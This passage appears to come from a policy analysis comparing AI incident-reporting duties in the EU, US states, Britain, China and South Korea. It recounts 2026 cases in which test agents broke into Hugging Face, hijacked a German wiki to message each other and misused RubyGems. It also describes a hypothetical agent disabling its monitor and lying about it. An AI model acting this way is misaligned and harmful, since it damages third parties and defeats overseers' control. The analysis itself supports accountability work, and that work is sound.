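Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update its report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a jailbreak materially undermines the case for accepting the risks. Two of the measure's examples fit a newly found jailbreak. One of the conditions that the developer had to list in the original report as invalidating its case may have come true, or new evidence may suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

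Suppose the developer had argued that its filters block nearly all hacking requests. A jailbreak that works on 16 out of 20 requests contradicts that argument, so the developer must update the report. The developer probably doesn't need to update it for a jailbreak that yields only instructions any scanner would detect.

The Code does not set a number of days for finishing the update. The developer must give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the update internally. A developer that spends three months on the update could therefore inform the office after the researcher has published the jailbreak.

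A separate rule requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, so the reports would eventually include some flaws that didn't require an earlier update. But a developer can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. Finding a jailbreak doesn't change the model, so a developer could argue that it has nothing to update. The developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

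A near miss does not need its own incident report, but it is a listed ground for updating the Model Report and reviewing the developer's whole safety framework. A near miss involving a similar model also counts, so one company's near miss may oblige its competitors to reassess their own models. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Act itself never mentions near misses. Developers that haven't signed the Code therefore have no explicit duty to track them.

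Even a signatory can act only on a near miss it knows about. A hospital that repelled an attack has little reason to find out which chatbot the attacker used. Under the Code, developers should search police and media reports, research papers and social media for serious incidents, and tell users and businesses where to report them. Failed attacks rarely appear in any of these sources. The AI Office may first learn of one months later, as a "related pattern" in the report on a successful attack.

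The successful breach falls under several deadlines. The developer has five days to report a cyberattack and 15 to report serious harm to patients' health, so it should work to the shorter deadline. The two-day deadline arguably applies too. The hospital got its admissions system back, but the disruption could still be irreversible because a patient who missed urgent treatment may never recover. A cautious developer would send a short first report within two days. If the jailbreak also works on two other companies' models, those companies don't have to report the attack, but they should check whether the jailbreak undermines their own Model Reports.

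### Misbehaviour that causes none of the listed harms

The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than everyday usage. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still lists four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that leaves its test environment and uses someone else's website without permission may cause none of these.

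In one disputed case, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, without permission in May 2026. The registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its agents had been doing harmless tasks and gathering public information. It filed no formal incident report, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, says the Act required that report, but Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be before it must be reported.

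A developer defending its silence would first point to the wording, since nobody was hurt, the registry recovered, and four days without new accounts is hard to call serious harm to property. Hennis makes a similar argument about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over, although accounts conflict on whether OpenAI formally reported that case. With a low threshold, the developer of a heavily used model might also have to file thousands of reports even if the model rarely misbehaves, and the important ones would be harder to spot.

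The argument for reporting relies on the same definition. An incident qualifies even if it leads to harm only "indirectly", and the clause on fundamental rights, unlike the others, omits the word "serious". An agent that opens strangers' private files may well breach data protection law, even if it does nothing with them. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems sets a higher bar. Only significant, large-scale interference with rights is reportable under it, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. But the Commission states in the draft that the guidance does not cover the Article 55 duty, so a model developer can borrow its reasoning but cannot rely on it. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

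The Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", but the Act's list of harms does not include such breaches. Signatories could argue that a breach counts only if it also causes a listed harm, since the Code gives the Act's definitions priority. The five-day deadline would then have little effect, and another provision requires signatories to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The better reading is that signatories should report a serious intrusion into another organisation's systems within five days, even while the damage is uncertain.

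Reporting such a case should do the developer little harm, at least on paper, because the Code's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to data breach notification under EU privacy law, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

If a model lies to its overseers in a sealed test and nothing outside the test is affected, this is not a serious incident on any reading of the definition. The result may still belong in the Model Report, because the Code treats deception and evading oversight as possible sources of systemic risk.

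### Models that never reach the market

The other disputed gap concerns models that misbehave before they are on the market. Developers often give their newest models difficult tasks long before release, and several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a provider covers a company that develops a model and places it on the market, so a model that never leaves the laboratory may have no provider, and therefore nobody with a duty to report. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have argued the exclusion puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that there is no clear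 consensus on how the office's powers apply to models still in testing.

The Commission takes a wider view, and told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. The recital on incident reporting, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, applies the reporting duty where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so this one supports the Commission's view but does not settle the matter.

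Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which remains subject to the Act. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has reached the real world, but its developer may have intended to keep it in a simulation. The Act's rules for high-risk systems describe real-world testing as planned in advance, with official approval and the informed consent of the people involved. An accidental escape is a poor fit for that description, though a test that gives the agent live internet access from the start is a better one.

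The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents that occur during real-world tests of high-risk systems before release, which shows that the Act can cover testing. But lawmakers wrote no equivalent clause for general-purpose models, and a developer could argue that they left it out on purpose.

How strong the case for reporting is depends on what happens to the model:

- If the agent runs on an internal version of a model already on sale, the case is strong. The Code generally treats versions with fewer safeguards as part of the same model.
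- If the developer releases the model later, the Commission's reading is plausible. It would be odd for the duty to begin only on release, because a report made then about an incident months earlier could hardly be "without undue delay".
- If the developer never releases the model, the exclusion is at its strongest. A company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous might then have no duty to report what the model did.

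Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report its models' breach of the AI company Hugging Face, but that small differences in the facts may exempt future incidents. A developer could more easily argue that the same intrusion fell outside the definition of a reportable incident if it left no lasting damage, or if the developer had no plans to sell the model.

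Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also presents it as an open question whether the rules cover escaped test models. Until the Commission issues guidance or a court decides, an unsure developer can report voluntarily. Article 2(8) requires even testing excluded from the AI Act to comply with other EU law.

### How outsiders can reach the AI Office

An ordinary researcher has no formal way to complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken its safety duties. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* summarises the three channels the office has opened to outsiders, but each is either closed to ordinary researchers or does not cover breaches of those duties.

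The first channel is for businesses that build their own AI systems on another company's model. Under Article 89(2), such a business can complain that the model's developer has infringed Articles 53 to 55, which include the duties to evaluate models and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the business must identify itself, explain why it qualifies, and give reasons for the complaint and enough information to assess it. The model must already be on the EU market. A bank that builds a help desk on a developer's model could use this channel if it had evidence that the developer had concealed a serious breach, though it may hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

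The second channel is a general complaints tool, open to any person or organisation. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that complainants need no professional connection to the company. The tool accepts only complaints about AI systems that the office supervises directly, and the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page rules out complaints about Articles 53 to 55. A researcher could use the tool to complain that one of these systems doesn't tell people they are talking to an AI, but not to allege that the developer breached Article 55 by ignoring a universal jailbreak in the underlying model.

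The third is the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which does cover developers of general-purpose models and lets people stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. It is limited to people with a professional connection to the developer. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. A red-teamer working under contract should therefore qualify, and could use the tool if the developer leaves a serious finding out of its Model Report. An unpaid researcher with an ordinary account probably doesn't qualify.

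The tool opened in November 2025, but legal protection for its users began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the developer does not retaliate against anyone who takes work-related information about systemic risks to the authorities. Contracted testers should still get legal advice before sending confidential material, because they may not know whether the disclosure is protected.

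The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, offers an indirect route. It can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which may lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk and so bring it under Article 55. Signatories must also take account of relevant information that the panel gives them or publishes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A researcher can write to the panel's members, but the Act's rules on classifying models give outsiders no right to demand an alert.

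A researcher can also write to the AI Office directly, without formal status as a complainant. If the flaw has already caused serious harm, the most effective step may be to send the developer a dated report with evidence that its model was involved. The developer then can't easily claim it was unaware, and the Code's deadlines start. The researcher could send the office a copy so that it knows when to expect the developer's own report.

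### Exploited vulnerabilities and high-risk systems

Some flaws also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital components. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of such a vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and do not replace a report to the AI Office.

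The EU's Cyber Resilience Act fits ordinary software better than it fits model behaviour. If attackers exploit a vulnerability in a downloadable assistant to steal users' files, the manufacturer should expect to report it. It is less clear whether the manufacturer must report a jailbreak that helps someone attack a hospital, because the weakness is in the assistant and the damage is elsewhere. An assistant that people use only through a website may fall outside the law. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, anyone, including a researcher, can formally report a security vulnerability to a designated national response team, anonymously if they wish. That team coordinates with the manufacturer but does not enforce the AI Act.

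Article 73 will separately require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). One event could then require two reports, one from the company that sells the recruitment system to the national authority and one from the developer of the underlying model to the AI Office. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026).

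## Reporting to authorities in the United States, Britain and elsewhere

Outside the EU, few laws require developers to tell the government when their models cause harm, and almost none cover weaknesses that haven't yet caused any. California has had a binding reporting rule for the most advanced models since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. Britain is still writing its rules. China sets a much shorter deadline, but its lawmakers wrote it for ordinary software.

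### What California counts as an incident

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. The law recognises four kinds:

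- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

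A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

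These conditions exclude many incidents. In the hypothetical hospital attack, an extortionist uses a jailbroken assistant to break in, and patients miss urgent treatment. The attack doesn't meet the condition about human oversight because a person directed it, and one hospital's two-day outage would probably fall below both the casualty and the damage thresholds. Nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model. The developer would therefore have no duty to report the attack in California, even if a patient died, whereas a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice would have at most five days to report it.

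### Deadlines, public reports and secrecy in California

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police. The law is unclear on whether this urgent notice replaces the ordinary report, so a careful developer would send both.

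Members of the public can also report incidents through a channel that the Office of Emergency Services must provide. The form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review reports from the public, including those from outside testers.

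Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary with anonymised, combined figures. In a year with only one or two incidents, the office may find it hard to publish anything useful without revealing which developers were involved.

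The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the act if they don't. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it is a weak deterrent. A lawsuit by the state would probably worry the company more.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines these whistleblowers as employees, so a red-teamer hired from an outside firm probably isn't covered.

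### When deception in a test counts

Whether many red-team findings are reportable in California depends on the exception for tests. For example, testers might give an agent a long task, let it discover that a monitoring program is slowing it down, and see it switch the program off and lie about it. If they built the scenario to find out whether the agent would do this, the result is not a critical safety incident, however alarming it is.

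Now suppose the agent uses the same deception in a hacking test meant only to measure whether it could break into a simulated server. The exception covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", so it would not apply. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, the 15 days begin, even though nobody has been hurt. The same applies to deception that staff notice while using the model for their own work.

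The model must also deceive the developer, and the deception must target the developer's own controls or monitoring. If an outside evaluator tests a model using the evaluator's own computers and monitoring system, and the model disables that system, it has arguably deceived only the evaluator.

The exception is reasonable because testers who look for deception are supposed to find it sometimes, and developers might look less hard if they had to report every success to the state. But a deliberate test may give the clearest warning anyone will get, and the exception allows that warning to go unreported. The developer also describes what a test was for, so after an awkward result it could be tempted to call a general test a test of deception. Testers can prevent this by writing down the purpose of each test before they run it, along with the definition of success, which they should write down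 in advance anyway.

Results that fall under the exception can still reach the state or the public. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which it can do in a system card. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. The developer may omit trade secrets and details that would endanger security from the published documents, and summaries leave out much else.

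### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment text that the New York State Senate (2026) published in January copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, including the exception for tests. A red-team finding that isn't reportable in one state therefore isn't reportable in the other.

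New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 72 hours can therefore begin before the developer finishes investigating, whereas in California a developer could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until then. If at noon on Tuesday 5 January 2027 a developer learns facts that make an incident likely, its report to New York is due by noon on Friday. Its report to California is due on 20 January, or perhaps later if the company takes time to confirm what happened. For urgent incidents, the deadline is 24 hours in both states.

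In New York, reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. IRMI's *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting* sets out the current statutory rules. As in California, the public can report incidents, the office doesn't have to review what they send, and the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The office may share reports with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The office's first annual summary is due in 2028.

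The office has two advantages over its Californian counterpart. Large frontier developers must each pay a proportionate share of its running costs, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget. It can also make rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, such as what a developer learned after an incident. If the definition proves too narrow to produce any reports, the office could ask for other information without waiting for a new law.

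Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, only large developers can be fined for failing to report, and only the attorney general can bring the case. Universities in New York are exempt when they do academic research.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an analysis for the think tank CEPA, Fischer and Presta (2026) write that it also takes effect at the start of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition. They conclude that no known case of an AI agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met that definition. If they are right, all three states might have received no mandatory reports about the kind of event that has worried governments most in 2026.

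### No federal duty yet

Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has escaped and attacked somebody. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is little help because it requires proof that the attacker intentionally gained unauthorised access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent acts by itself. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits.

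Members of Congress have proposed several reporting laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's requirements on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and a clause that would restrict state laws for three years.

In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two co-sponsors from each party. It would give developers 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the earlier draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

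The bill's definition of an incident resembles California's with some of the conditions removed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it covers unauthorised access to weights and loss of control even if no one is hurt. If an agent escaped its developer's control and broke into another company's servers, that would be much more likely to qualify than under California's definition. But the bill keeps the exception for deception in a designed evaluation, so deliberate red-team findings of that kind would not be reportable either.

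A different bill, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, as well as security breaches and safety incidents, to the Secretary of Commerce (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to Require Reporting of Critical AI Incidents*). Red teams often discover dangerous capabilities long before anyone misuses them, so this proposal comes closest to a federal duty to report test results.

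None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July and lists no later action. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal reporting proposals tend to come with limits on state law. In an announcement republished by Capitol Releases, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promise a uniform national standard to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". In September, senators were working on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

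Earlier federal attempts have not removed the state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though the new Congress could still set a federal standard.

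Developers can fairly complain about duplication. Once New York's and Illinois's laws apply alongside California's, developers will have to report a single incident to three states, and to the EU's AI Office if they sell the model in the EU. California and New York have partly addressed this by allowing their agencies to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as their own, though developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report. A federal law that overrode the state laws without imposing an equivalent duty would end the only mandatory AI incident reports that American authorities can now expect.

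### Britain's plans

Britain has no law that specifically requires AI developers to report incidents involving their models. On 12 October 2026 its AI minister announced plans to change this. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) promised a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, and said that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre will help work out how to respond to and contain such incidents.

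The government chose to extend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. In a speech the same day, Narayan said the changes would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Near misses would be an important addition, because the American state laws omit them and the EU's Code does not require incident reports for them.

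The UK government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation will set out the details after consultation with industry. The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

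The bill was designed for essential services, such as hospitals and power networks, and for the technology companies that supply them. As introduced in November 2025, it would require these organisations to notify their regulator of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. The hospital in the hypothetical attack would probably have to report, but might not know that the attacker had used an AI model. The developer has the conversation logs, so the new duties would be much more useful if they applied to developers too.

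Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the results would depend on which organisations the rules cover, what counts as "frontier" and how the government defines an incident. Baker also pointed out that developers have often discovered break-ins by their agents weeks or months later. A 24-hour deadline would achieve little in such cases unless companies also had to monitor their agents.

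For now, developers decide whether to tell the British government about dangerous test results. The AI Security Institute's testing is also voluntary, and other governments can interrupt it. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, and that the institute has since resumed its tests, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

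### China's two-day rule for software vulnerabilities

Since 1 September 2021, China's *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* have required companies that provide hardware or software in the country to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The report names the product and version and describes the vulnerability's technical features, likely harm and reach. Companies must report even if they haven't seen an attack or finished a fix.

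The rules also generally bar researchers from publishing a vulnerability before the company has a fix, and they bar researchers from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual other than the product's maker. A researcher in China who found a vulnerability in an American product could tell its developer but not CERT/CC.

It is unclear how far the rules apply to AI models. They clearly cover the ordinary code around a model, such as a flaw in a chat app that exposes users' files, but a jailbreak may not fit the software definition of a vulnerability. A provider that classified jailbreaks as DeepSeek did in its 2025 reply to CERT/CC would conclude that it had nothing to report under these rules.

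China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI may apply instead. They require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem (for instance, by retraining the model), and report to the authorities. But the measures cover what China considers illegal content, which includes political speech as well as dangerous instructions.

Critics worry that the Chinese state exploits the vulnerabilities it collects. Most software can't be fixed within two days, so the government learns of many weaknesses while users are still exposed. The ministry shares the reports with the police and the national cybersecurity response team. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced ways for the information to reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule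 had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

This evidence is circumstantial, since neither publication links a specific mandatory report to a specific attack. A government also has legitimate reasons to want early warning, such as protecting its power grid. But the vulnerability-reporting rule in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, so it gives authorities much less information that would be useful for new attacks. Any country that decides to collect unfixed jailbreaks should keep the people who receive them separate from its intelligence services, or researchers and foreign developers will have good reason not to cooperate.

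The Chinese authorities take the reporting system seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered the Log4Shell vulnerability and told the American foundation that maintains the affected software. Chinese media reported that the ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the vulnerability to it.

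### South Korea's duty to submit results

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This submission resembles the EU's Model Report more than an incident report, because developers must make it even if nothing has gone wrong.

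The ministry can investigate a company and order it to comply. The maximum fine for disobeying is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. That is too small to deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so enforcement depends mainly on the ministry's orders and the publicity they attract.

### The rules compared

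| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority if urgent | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another authority if urgent | Exempt from freedom-of-information law; anonymised annual summary | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
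| United States, federal | No clear duty; bills pending | None | None | None | None |
| Britain, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Significant cyber incident; AI rules to follow | 24 hours, then 72 hours for the full report | Sector regulator and National Cyber Security Centre | Sharing abroad limited to certain partner countries | £17 million or 4% of turnover, in the bill as introduced |
| China, vulnerability rules | Vulnerability in a hardware or software product | Two days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Shared within the state; limits on sending details abroad | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |
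| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Training above 10^26 operations | No incident deadline in the act | Ministry of Science and ICT | No general publication | 30 million won, for disobeying an order |

### A universal jailbreak that has harmed nobody

Suppose the researcher has told all three developers, all large, about the universal hacking jailbreak, and there is no sign that anyone else has used it.

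California does not require any of the developers to report the jailbreak, because nobody has stolen weights or suffered harm, and the models did not deceive their developers, since the researcher got around the safeguards. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. The researcher could fill in the public form but would struggle to explain why the event qualifies. The jailbreak may still affect what the developers publish. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knows of a serious hole in its safeguards would take a legal risk if it praised them in its next system card.

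From January 2027, New York and Illinois will not require jailbreaks to be reported either, unless New York's new office uses its rule-making power to ask for such findings. Federal law does not require it. The FRONTIER Act would probably not change that, because a jailbroken model still does what its user wants, which is hard to describe as loss of control. Moran's bill might, if the help that the jailbreak unlocks counts as a dangerous capability.

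In Britain the developers could report the jailbreak to the AI Security Institute but don't have to. Even a future duty to report near misses might not apply, because nobody has attempted an attack. The duty would be more likely to apply if a criminal used the jailbreak in a failed attack on a hospital.

South Korea does not require a separate report on the jailbreak. Developers above its threshold should account for it in their risk management, and the ministry might learn of it from the results they submit, as the EU's AI Office might from an updated Model Report.

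China is the only one of these countries where a provider might have to report the jailbreak to the state within days. If an assistant is available there and its provider accepts that the jailbreak is a product vulnerability, the provider has two days to report it. If the provider treats it as a content problem, the duty to report illegal content may apply instead. A researcher working in China would be allowed to inform the three developers, but asking CERT/CC to coordinate the case could break the rules if the authorities considered the jailbreak a vulnerability.

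## What regulators do with reports, and how the incidents of 2026 reached them

AI agents broke into or took over other organisations' systems several times in 2026, and these incidents gave authorities their first real practice in handling reports about general-purpose AI. Five cases reached the authorities by different routes and at very different speeds. People outside the developer were the first to notice at least two of them. How each authority responded depended on its legal powers, which in the EU became much stronger on 2 August 2026, and on whether it had enough staff to use them.

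### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Between 10 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 production workers (parts of the service that handles datasets), gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

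Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

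On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them because of the break-in. This is how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers, a detail that Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

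OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, 11 days after the intrusion began and one day after finding the link. European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before going public (Foo, 2026). If the Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach ran from 20 July, OpenAI told the Commission in time, although a private briefing may contain less than a formal report.

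OpenAI could have acted much sooner. An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several missed signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. These signs were the best chance to prevent a serious incident, but they probably didn't amount to one themselves, so no reporting deadline would have applied.

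OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what the agents had done. Their 91-page analysis found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. But OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so it could not cover why staff had let the evaluation run in May. A regulator that wants to know why would have to ask OpenAI for the records.

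A week after its first statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services during the same incident. The full technical report followed on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI had found the link. An authority that relied only on the first statement would have underestimated how many organisations the incident affected.

### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring of 2026. They made roughly 18,000 posts over two months and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. That was more than three months after the events, counting from the end of May.

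Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks by then, so the company had time to speak publicly sooner. Outsiders may still have found the wiki first, if OpenAI heard about their discovery before the public did.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires for serious incidents. It is also unclear which duty OpenAI thought it was fulfilling, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm.

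OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, but according to Euractiv, the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Informal contact can be faster than a report, but it lets the company choose what to cover, whereas a formal report has to follow the Commission's template. Regnier said that reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the corrective measures the company will take.

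### The Medicare portal

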